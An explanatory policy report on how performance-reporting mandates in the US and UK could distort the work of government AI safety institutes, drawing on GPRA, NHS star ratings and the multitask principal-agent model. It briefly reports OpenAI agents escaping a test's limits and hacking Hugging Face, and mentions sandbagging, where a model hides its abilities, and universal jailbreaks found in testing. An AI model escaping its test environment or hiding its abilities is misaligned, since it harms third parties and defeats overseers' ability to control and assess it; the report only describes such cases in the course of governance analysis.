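# How performance reporting mandates could distort government AI safety institutes

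## AI safety institutes and government performance reporting

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and several other countries have followed. The British and American institutes sit inside larger departments that are subject to performance reporting mandates, which are legal or administrative duties to state goals and measures and to report results against them on a fixed schedule, usually yearly. Governments have placed such duties on hospitals, drug reviewers, patent offices, job-training schemes and research funders, and evaluators have studied the effects there for decades. Nobody has yet measured the effects at an AI safety institute, so any claim that reporting distorts an institute's work is an inference from these older cases.

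### What the two institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is best known for model evaluation, which is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of that year. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can help somebody carry out a cyberattack. In tests of safeguards, staff try to get past the refusals and filters that a developer has built in. In one exercise on biological misuse, with OpenAI and Anthropic, the testers found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests.

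UK AISI also does research that is not specific to one model. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists work on alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that do not). The institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, gives away much of its testing software, and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments.

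Its American counterpart (called the US center here because its official name keeps changing) does much of the same work. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, looks for back doors and other covert behaviour in foreign systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and guards American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed support for AI adoption throughout the American economy first among the center's five focus areas. UK AISI's own list includes nothing comparable. The difference matters for reporting because a body that promotes adoption would measure success differently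 from one that looks for dangers.

Both bodies have changed name and mission since 2023. The British government opened its AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, which Beaumont described as a move to a more focused remit. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, he also turned its mandate towards national security risks and foreign developments. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

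UK AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that the Prime Minister would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The transfer may still be under way. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors at the end of November, appeared on a website that still placed the institute within DSIT. The US center's position is also unsettled. It has no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

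The two differ considerably in size. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. DSIT (2026), in its annual report for 2025–26, counted £240 million for the institute within a four-year research budget, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October without stating the period. The US center receives $10 million a year from Congress. IFP calculates that a loan from a federal technology fund brought that to about $15 million in 2026. ABC News put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put British funding at almost six times the American level and British staff numbers at more than three times. The two funding ratios probably differ because only Transformer counted the loan. NIST (2026), in a budget presentation, planned to raise the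 center's budget to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan.

Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how fragile this makes the British arrangement. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. The US center also relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that the Commerce Department had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center needs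 no permission to test open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and NIST lists evaluations of two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. For closed models, a count of tests before release would reflect the companies' willingness to cooperate as well as the institute's effort.

### From inputs to outcomes

People who design performance measures usually think of public work as a chain from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. In 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of the best closed ones. The inputs were staff time, computing power and access to the models. The activity was the testing. The output, meaning what the institute produced, was a published finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from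 a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An outcome is the change that the output is meant to bring about. Here it might be that hospitals and banks, knowing how soon attackers will have such tools for free, fix their systems earlier, and fewer break-ins succeed.

The institute has less control over each later step in this chain. It can schedule a test but cannot make a bank act on the result. If break-ins did fall, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the finding. Outputs are tempting to report because they are easy to count and clearly attributable to the institute.

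Three more terms describe what officials do with the numbers. An indicator is a number they track as a sign of performance, without requiring it to reach a set level. One example is DSIT's count of new British start-ups worth more than $1 billion, which rose from 8 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. A target is a level a body is expected to reach by a date. The government wanted gigabit-capable broadband to be available to 85% of premises by the end of 2025, and coverage had reached 86% by that July. A sanction is a penalty or reward tied to the reported result, such as dismissal, a budget change or a place in a public ranking. DSIT's report attaches no sanction to either the start-up count or broadband coverage.

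Results are due at the end of each reporting cycle, usually a financial year, but evidence about outcomes often takes longer to arrive. DSIT's report for 2025–26 includes a measure of how often other researchers cite British work, and the latest figure is for 2022.

### American reporting laws

The American system is based on the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA), which Congress passed to make federal agencies account for results as well as spending. The Act required each agency to write a strategic plan covering at least five years, an annual plan with performance goals and indicators, and an annual report comparing results with those goals. The first strategic plans were due in 1997 and the first reports in 2000.

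Agencies choose their own goals under GPRA, though they must consult Congress on the strategic plan and send the annual plan to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. The reports go to the President and Congress. An agency that misses a goal must explain why, and either set out how and when it will reach the goal or say why it was impractical. The Act contains no fines or automatic budget cuts. Goals must normally be measurable, but OMB may let an agency describe a successful programme in words if it cannot sensibly put a goal into numbers, an exception that suits research bodies.

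President George W. Bush's administration wanted results to count for more in budget decisions, so in 2002 OMB introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a set of about 25 questions that it applied to one programme at a time. Results made up half of the score, and the programme's purpose, planning and management made up the rest. Agency staff proposed the measures and supplied the evidence, but OMB's budget examiners made the final decision on both the measures and the score. OMB rated programmes effective, moderately effective, adequate or ineffective. If a programme lacked acceptable measures or data, OMB rated it "results not demonstrated", however well it did on the other questions.

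OMB used PART's verdicts in preparing the President's budget, where a poor verdict could count against a programme. No formula set funding from the scores, though, and Congress still decided what to spend. From 2006 OMB also published the verdicts on a website. PART thus moved much of the judgement about programmes from the agencies to OMB. The Obama administration dropped it.

The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which President Obama signed in January 2011, kept the plans and reports required by the 1993 law and added a faster cycle for priority goals. The heads of large agencies choose a few of these goals to reach within about two years, name an official to lead each one, and review progress every quarter. OMB sets further goals that cut across agencies and publishes progress on a website, so the readers include OMB, Congress and the public.

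The 2010 Act, unlike the 1993 Act, specifies what happens when an agency misses a goal. If OMB finds that an agency has missed a goal for one year, the agency must send OMB an improvement plan. After two years in a row, the agency must tell Congress what the administration will do about it. After three, OMB must send Congress recommendations, which can include cutting or ending the programme. These duties apply to whole agencies, and the US center meets them through the Commerce Department and NIST.

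### British targets and plans

Britain built its system through budget negotiations, without a general statute like GPRA. In 1998 Tony Blair's government gave departments three-year budgets and in return asked them for Public Service Agreements, published statements of objectives and targets that each department negotiated with the Treasury. The first round contained several hundred targets. By 2007 the government had cut the system to 30 cross-departmental agreements.

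Departments reported their progress to Parliament and the public, but the most attentive readers were the Treasury and, from 2001, the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, a small team that followed selected targets in health, education, crime and transport. There was no set penalty for missing a target, but a minister and senior officials could have to attend a meeting where the Prime Minister went through the figures with them.

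English hospitals faced a much harsher version. Between 2001 and 2005, NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, received an annual rating of zero to three stars. Ministers set the key targets, many of them for waiting times. The Department of Health calculated the first ratings, and an inspectorate took over in 2003. Patients, journalists and the trusts' own staff could read the results. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control, while chief executives of trusts with zero stars could lose their jobs. No other regime described here tied such direct personal consequences to a published number.

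The coalition government that took office in 2010 abolished Public Service Agreements. Departments wrote other kinds of plan until 2021, when the government introduced outcome delivery plans, which remain the model. Each department agrees a few priority outcomes with the Treasury and the Cabinet Office and chooses indicators for those outcomes. It then publishes the results in its annual report, and DSIT's *Accountability report* names Parliament as the annual report's primary user.

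DSIT's experience suggests how loose this arrangement can be. The department agreed its plan for 2025–26 internally and did not publish it. The plan had three outcomes, which DSIT replaced with four in December 2025 after a change of Secretary of State, and the annual report judged the whole year by the new set. A disappointing figure leads mostly to commentary. British spending on research and development fell from 2.69% of GDP in 2022 to 2.64% in 2023. When reporting whether performance had met expectations, DSIT noted a decline from the pandemic peak and added that Britain was still fourth in the G7.

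### The case for accountability

There are good reasons to want more than this from an AI safety institute. One is the money, since the two sums announced for UK AISI come to £360 million. Another is that governments can use the findings. Neither institute regulates companies, but Transformer reports that UK AISI's work feeds into regulation. In 2026 the American administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The US center seems to have run tests shortly beforehand, but to have had little influence on the decision. If such tests came to determine whether a company may sell a product, the company and the public would both have a strong claim to know how the testers reached their results.

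The institutes' secrecy strengthens the case for performance reporting. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a jailbreak or a way to make a dangerous pathogen would help people who want to cause harm, and because developers let UK AISI see how they build their models. But secrecy can also hide poor tests or a lenient reading of the results. The institutes depend on the companies they examine, and several of UK AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is not evidence of bias, since people with this expertise mostly work at such companies, but it gives outsiders a reason to want records they can check.

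Legislators in the US and Britain have been asking their governments about AI testing. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that the US center had orders to stop publishing its test findings. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to Britain's AI minister, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. She asked how confident the government was in developers' own testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A committee can ask such questions at any time, but an annual report against stated goals lets it ask the same question every year and compare the answers.

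### What reporting could change

A duty to report could alter an institute's work, starting with what it measures. Suppose a department asked UK AISI for the number of models it tested each year. Staff could raise the number by running one short, standard test on many similar models, and would have less reason to invent tests for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. If the extra tests taught nobody anything, running them would be gaming, which means improving a reported number in ways that do not serve, or that harm, its purpose.

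Reporting mandates could also shift priorities, even if every reported number were accurate. Staff who are busy with the tests that count are not available for other work, and at a center with about $15 million a year, moving a handful of them changes a large part of the programme. This shift of effort or money from unmeasured to measured work is usually called crowding out. Long-horizon research, whose results are uncertain and take longer than one reporting cycle to appear, looks especially exposed. Beaumont mentions experiments on detecting "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A team could spend two years on that problem and have nothing to put in either annual report.

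Performance reporting could also affect what an institute publishes. A count of reports would reward splitting one study into three. A target for the number of vulnerabilities that developers fix could make staff reluctant to write about a company that had refused to fix one, particularly if they needed its permission to test the next model. But an institute with a legal duty to report its results every year would be harder to silence than one that publishes only when its superiors allow it.

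## What the American and British institutes are asked to report

NIST has proposed that Congress could judge the US center by the number of test reports it publishes in a year. The proposal is part of a budget request for the 2027 US financial year, which began in October 2026, and Congress has not yet settled funding for that year. Members of the House have separately proposed an annual report on the center. British reporting is much vaguer. DSIT describes UK AISI's achievements in its annual report but has published no measure specific to the institute.

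### NIST's count of test reports

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asks for about $16 million more for the center, on top of a base of $11 million. The total of $27 million is slightly less than the $28 million in NIST's budget presentation. The center's increase is the only one above inflation in a request that would cut most of NIST's other research. Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced, or "frontier", models, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

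NIST would create 34 posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. It allows for vacancies in the first year by budgeting for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Their pay and benefits come to about $5.1 million, just under a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, communications and equipment.

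In return, NIST offers Congress one performance measure, the number of published rapid testing and evaluation reports on frontier models. It forecasts that number with and without the increase. The last column below shows the annual increase divided by the number of extra reports. This assumes Congress pays the same $16 million every year, although NIST has so far requested it only for 2027.

| Financial year | Reports with the increase | Reports without it | Extra reports | Cost per extra report |
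|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 | $4.0 million |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 | 6 | $2.7 million |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3 million |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3 million |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3 million |
| All five years | 54 | 23 | 31 | $2.6 million |

Because NIST gives a level for each year, the figures work more like targets than an indicator. Missing them carries no penalty, though it could be awkward the next time NIST asks for money. The request's table gives no results for earlier years, so readers cannot tell whether four reports a year would be a rise or a fall.

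Neither the first-year cost of $4 million per test report nor the five-year average of $2.6 million shows whether the money was well spent. A member of Congress could reasonably ask why a report cost so much in the first year, and might take the later fall to $2.3 million as a sign of growing efficiency.

Dividing the budget increase by the number of extra reports treats all the new money as spending on reports, but it would also pay for other work. NIST also wants the center to analyse Chinese models, follow the progress of AI around the world and develop better tests. Some of the spending in 2027, such as the $1.8 million for equipment, would still be useful in later years. Counting only the $11 million for rapid testing gives about $2.8 million per extra report. Dividing the whole $27 million by all eight reports gives about $3.4 million per report. By 2029 that average would fall to roughly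 $2.3 million, almost the same as for a center without the increase.

Reports also vary too much to serve as a unit of output. One might describe a week of standard tests on a single model, while another might follow months of work with biologists on whether several models could help someone make a pathogen. NIST sets no minimum for the depth of a report or the number of models it covers, so the center could halve its cost per report by halving the testing behind each one.

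The ratio also cannot reflect what readers do with the findings. A single report might justify the entire increase in spending if it led hospitals to drop a model with a hidden back door. Four reports that repeated what developers had already published would be worth very little, even at a tenth of the price. To judge the spending, Congress would need to know who used the reports and what they did differently as a result.

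The number of extra reports is uncertain. If Congress grants the increase, nobody will see how many reports the center would have published without it, so the comparison will still depend on a forecast NIST made while requesting the money.

The measure counts only published reports, so if Congress took it seriously, the center would get no credit for a classified finding for the defence department, even though NIST wants the center to look for threats to national security. It would also get no credit for voluntary standards or for a long study of how to detect a model that hides its abilities. When companies were slow to give access, the easiest way to reach eight reports might be to test more open-weight models. These are inferences from the measure's wording, since the center has not yet worked under it.

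### What Congress has provided

President Trump signed the last full-year funding law for the Commerce Department on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In a statement accompanying the law, quoted by the budget-analysis site Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's research on AI and up to $10 million to the center. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the center.

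For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) has proposed up to $15 million, a little over half of what NIST requested. Part of that would have to fund research grants for securing AI chips and verifying their locations, so the money for testing would rise by less than $5 million. The committee did not adopt NIST's count of reports in its instructions for the center. NIST forecast how many reports it would publish with the full increase and with no increase, but not how many it would publish with $15 million.

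The House committee prefers to ask for specific documents by set dates. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to publish guidance on the security of open-source models and produce a voluntary framework for managing the security of AI systems, covering matters such as supply chains, access to data and continuous monitoring. The committee can easily check whether these documents appear on time, but it did not ask NIST to find out whether they make anyone safer, which is much harder to establish.

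The Senate has its own version of the Commerce bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make America more competitive. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before the center received a full-year budget.

They had not done so when the financial year began on 1 October. Congress passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps the government running. It expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. On 8 December, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced another stopgap, which would provide full-year money only for Congress, military construction and veterans'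 affairs. So more than two months into the year, the center still did not know whether it would have money for eight reports or four.

### Three proposals for a law

The US center has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary can rename or redirect it, as has already happened. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026; H.R. 9363) would write it into law for five years as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 18 June.

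Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 16 June, the Commerce Secretary would report on the center every year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The report would describe the center's budget, its consultations with other parts of government, and any goals, priorities and "metrics for guiding and evaluating" its activities. It would also assess how American AI compares with that of foreign adversaries, which skills the center lacks, and which new AI capabilities could affect national or economic security.

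This is a limited duty. The Secretary need only describe "any" metrics, so a Secretary who had set none could probably comply by saying so. The clause also doesn't require the Secretary to report results. GPRA requires agencies to compare results with goals, but a department as large as Commerce can comply without setting a goal for one small center. Under H.R. 9363, two committees would at least learn how the center's managers judge its work, or that they have no settled way of doing so.

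The timing also favours plans over results. The Secretary would have to report within 90 days of the President's budget proposal for the year in question, which normally reaches Congress months before that year begins. A report on 2028 could therefore list the tests the center hoped to run that year but not their results. It would arrive while Congress was deciding how much to spend, but it would go to two committees that write science and technology policy, not to the appropriations committees, which handle annual funding. The first report the bill would require is for 2027, and its deadline passed in the summer of 2026.

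One of the assessments, a yearly comparison of American and foreign AI for the committees, could become an unofficial score for the center. If China caught up, legislators might blame the center, even though companies' spending, export controls and the supply of researchers affect the outcome far more than the center's work does. Managers who felt that the comparison reflected on them might prefer to test models and tasks that showed American companies doing well.

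The bill would also have the center assess whether developers adopt its voluntary standards and what prevents them from doing so. Adoption may be a more useful measure. It is closer to an outcome than the number of standards published, because it requires a company to change what it does. It would still not show that the standards prevented harm, and the bill does not make it one of the center's own metrics. The center's director would decide whether to publish an evaluation, so the bill itself would not require any of the reports that NIST proposes to count.

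The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the main dispute was about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which would allow Congress to provide that much but would not itself provide it. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, and he expected to have a better idea by the time the full House voted. That vote does not seem to have taken place.

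In February, Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced a different bill, S. 3952. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would make it the center's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It lists 17 functions, including adversarial testing, detecting AI-generated content, and listing occupations that need more training. The part on the center and its testing facilities also includes a progress report. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

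The House and Senate bills would lead to different measures even if both required identical reports. A center under H.R. 9363 would spend much of its time evaluating advanced systems for security risks, so counting evaluations would seem natural. Under S. 3952, the obvious things to count would be guidelines, toolkits and the meetings of agencies and companies that the center would have to convene twice a year. A single number would miss much of either center's work, but a count of test reports would be an especially poor measure of the work under S. 3952.

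The Great American AI Act is broader than both. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June. It would put existing federal AI programmes into law and let federal rules override state ones for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call lists the US center among those programmes and says the draft also has provisions on frontier model safety. By July, part of the draft had become a separate bill that would require audits and transparency reports from AI developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

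The center might benefit more from developers' reports than from a report on its own work. If companies had to disclose their own tests, the center's staff could check those results and spend more time on dangers the companies had overlooked. But the duty to report would fall on the companies, and the number of reports they filed would not measure how well the center did its job. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

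### What DSIT reports about UK AISI

DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 presents UK AISI through a few achievements, including tests of more than 30 models, a technical staff of over 100, agreements that give the institute access to the main developers' models, and a first Frontier AI Trends Report. Only the tests and the trends report are outputs. The staff are an input, and much of the testing depends on the agreements. DSIT also claims influence for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, by calling it an international reference point, but doesn't say how many users it has.

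These facts are useful to somebody who has never heard of the institute, but they do not show whether it had a good or poor year. The 30 models appear to be a running total since the institute opened in 2023, and DSIT does not state how many the institute tested in 2025–26 or hoped to test. DSIT names the trends report as a key achievement but gives no example of a decision the report changed.

DSIT places the institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", which covers online safety, cyber security and AI. It tracks one key indicator for the whole outcome, the share of British adults who report coming across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks. The share was 63% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 2024, and 66% in 2025. The figures come from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that covers about 50 types of harm.

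The indicator does not fit its outcome particularly well, since DSIT says the outcome has a special focus on children and the survey figure is for adults. It fits UK AISI's work even less well, because the institute could discover that a new model helps people make biological weapons, and persuade the developer to fix it, without changing the figure. The figure could also fall because social media companies removed more abuse, even while the risks from advanced AI grew. UK AISI's criminal misuse team studies AI-enabled fraud, which gives its work some overlap with the indicator, but the survey could not isolate that team's effect.

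Under a different outcome, DSIT does have an indicator for the share of businesses that use AI, which rose from 10% in January 2024 to 25% in January 2026. None of the department's 12 key indicators tracks the dangers that UK AISI tests for, and its list of ten principal risks does not name advanced AI. Ministers would have to look elsewhere to learn whether AI was becoming more dangerous.

For the previous year, 2024–25, DSIT had no published set of priority outcomes and metrics, according to its *Performance report* (2025). It tracked ten indicators, including research spending, broadband coverage and harmful online content, but none concerned AI. The report mentioned only two things about the institute, its change of name in February 2025 and its new team on criminal misuse. DSIT was then working on better outcomes and metrics. A year later it was updating its indicators again, so it could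 still add a measure for AI risk.

Frequent changes of priority have made such a measure harder to establish. After the general election of July 2024, one of DSIT's three priorities was to use technology for good, which included the safe development of new technologies. In February 2025 the department replaced these priorities with economic growth, government productivity and empowering citizens. Trust in technology remained only as part of the third. It regained its own heading in the current outcomes, which date from December 2025. These changes did not alter the work of testing a model for dangerous capabilities, but the heading under which DSIT would have reported that work changed twice in 17 months.

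The delivery plan for 2025–26 is unpublished, so outsiders do not know whether it contains targets for UK AISI. If it does, they could affect the institute's choices just as published targets would, and neither Parliament nor researchers could easily detect the effect. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may also bring a different set of outcomes, because another department will have to decide how to account for the institute.

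### What is in force

Most of the specific reporting requirements for the American institute are still proposals, and the requirements already in force apply to organisations much larger than the institutes.

| Requirement | Status in early December 2026 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| GPRA plans and reports | In force, through the Commerce Department and NIST | Goals and results for the wider agency |
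| NIST's count of test reports | Proposed in the 2027 budget request | Eight reports in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, if Congress pays |
| House committee's instructions for 2027 | Proposed | Chip-security grants, and AI security guidance within 180 days |
| H.R. 9363 | Approved by a House committee | An annual report to two committees, including any metrics |
| S. 3952 | Introduced in the Senate | 17 functions and a progress report |
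| Great American AI Act | Draft, with one part now a separate bill | A legal basis for the center, and duties for developers |
| DSIT's annual report | In force | Outcomes and indicators for the whole department |

Neither government appears to have published an outcome measure for AI risk. The only American number that directly concerns the center is a count of outputs, and it depends on money that Congress has not granted. Britain has almost no measures specific to its institute. Since neither body has a published target of its own in force, any pressure from reporting probably comes, for now, from the expectations of ministers, budget officials and legislators. That would change first in the United States, if Congress funded NIST's increase and then asked each year whether the promised reports had appeared.

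## Why rewarding measured work can harm unmeasured work

If Congress started asking every year whether the promised test reports had appeared, the number of reports would probably become a poorer guide to the US center's work. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, two social science laws from the 1970s, give reasons to expect this, but they are less precise about what would happen to uncounted work. Economists usually study that question with a model from 1991, which also shows when rewarding counted work does more good than harm.

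### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British experience that he first gave in 1975, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In an encyclopaedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled that he had meant this as a humorous aside and had only limited evidence for it.

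The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed two "pessimistic laws". The first is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second is that heavier use makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

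One of Campbell's examples shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This harmed the justice system as well as inflating the rate. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

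Goodhart's law is about the link between a number and what people use it to predict. That link can break even if every figure is accurate and nobody cheats. Campbell's claim is broader because it also covers damage to the work itself, and he expected the harm to grow as a measure is used more in making decisions. He pointed out that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting returns, although elections had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while officials had until recently made little use of the census.

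At the US center, Goodhart's law would mean that the number of reports no longer measured how much staff had learned about AI. Campbell's second law would mean that the testing itself got worse, for example because staff chose AI models that were quick to test.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is more absolute than either original. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe recent attempts in machine learning to distinguish cases where pursuing a proxy still serves the real goal from cases where it does harm.

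People can also waste effort inflating a measure when its readers are not fooled. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider people who can alter the data that a statistician uses to score them. A statistician who knows how hard it is to alter the data can work out how much people will inflate it and correct the scores. But people go on inflating, because anyone who stopped would get a lower score. Similarly, if members of Congress assumed that the center padded its count with thin reports and discounted the total, the center could look bad in any year when it did not pad.

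### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. The paper shows that the same reward can have both effects, because it encourages effort and also steers it towards the task that pays.

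A simple version of their model fits an AI institute whose staff do two kinds of work. They put effort e₁ into test reports, which officials count, and effort e₂ into research, which nobody counts. They have motivation m for each unit of effort on either kind of work, because they find it interesting or important. Officials then add a reward b for each unit of effort on reports, which could be money, praise or a better chance of keeping the budget.

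Effort is also a burden on the staff, equal to (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + γe₁e₂. The squared terms make each extra hour harder than the last. Gamma (γ) is the degree to which work on one task makes the other harder. The tasks do not interfere with each other when γ is zero, and they compete for almost exactly the same time and energy when it is close to 1.

Staff add effort to each task until one more unit costs them as much as it brings. For reports and research respectively, that gives:

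b + m = e₁ + γe₂

m = e₂ + γe₁

Solving the two equations together gives the effort on each task, as long as γ lies between −1 and 1 and neither effort comes out negative:

e₁ = (b + m − γm)/(1 − γ²)

e₂ = (m − γ(b + m))/(1 − γ²)

The reward b raises e₁ and, if γ is positive, lowers e₂. The table shows a case with m = 1 and γ = 0.5. Its last two columns give the total value of the work, counting a unit of effort on reports as worth 1.

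| Reward (b) | Effort on reports (e₁) | Effort on research (e₂) | Total value if research is worth 3 | Total value if research is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If research is worth three times as much as reports, a reward of 1 cuts the total value by a quarter, even though officials would see the number of reports triple and staff's combined effort would rise from 1.33 to 2. If the two tasks are equally valuable, the same reward raises the total value by half.

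Each extra unit of reward raises effort on reports by 1/(1 − γ²) and lowers effort on research by γ/(1 − γ²). As long as some research effort remains, the reward therefore reduces total value only if γ times the value of research is greater than the value of reports. If γ is 0.5, research must be worth more than twice as much as reports. If the two are worth the same, the reward always increases total value, because γ is less than 1.

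These totals leave out the burden of the work on staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom include that burden, along with the risk that a badly measured result will deny someone a deserved reward, and they reach the same dividing line. They also find that a reward can be too large even when some reward is useful. With equal values and a perfectly accurate measure, the best reward in this example is 0.5 under their formula. Above that, the extra reports are worth less than the effort they take and the research they displace.

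Once research has fallen to zero, a larger reward can only add reports. In the case where research is worth 3, total value would return to 2.67 at a reward of about 1.67. This recovery depends on reports keeping their full value with no research behind them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider jobs where the measured part is worthless without the rest. Their example is a builder who could finish a house on time but take no care over it. They show that if time spent on speed reduces time spent on care by the same amount, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. An AI institute that stopped developing new tests might similarly publish reports on time using methods that no longer revealed much about the latest AI models.

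### What managers can observe

How much of an institute's work goes uncounted depends partly on how visible it is. Wilson (1993) argued in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that police forces have no real measure of overall success. The police may not be responsible for a rise or fall in murders. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, describe what officers do and may have no relationship to how safe a city is.

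In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the same political scientist sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs and their outcomes. He used "outputs" to mean daily work, such as what an officer does on patrol, as well as any finished product.

| | Outcomes are observable | Outcomes are not observable |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are observable | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
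| Outputs are not observable | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or a police patrol |

An army appears twice because what its officers can observe changes between peace and war. In peacetime, they can watch every drill but cannot tell whether the training would win a war. In battle, they cannot see what many of their soldiers are doing, but they soon find out who won.

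Model evaluation at an AI institute looks mostly procedural. A manager can check which model the staff tested, how often they ran each test and whether they followed the protocol, but cannot see the attack that the test helped to prevent. Some more immediate results are visible, though. If testers find a way around a developer's safeguards, they can try it again a month later and see whether it still works. Wilson similarly advised the police to give up on citywide statistics and compare particular neighbourhoods before and after officers tried to improve them.

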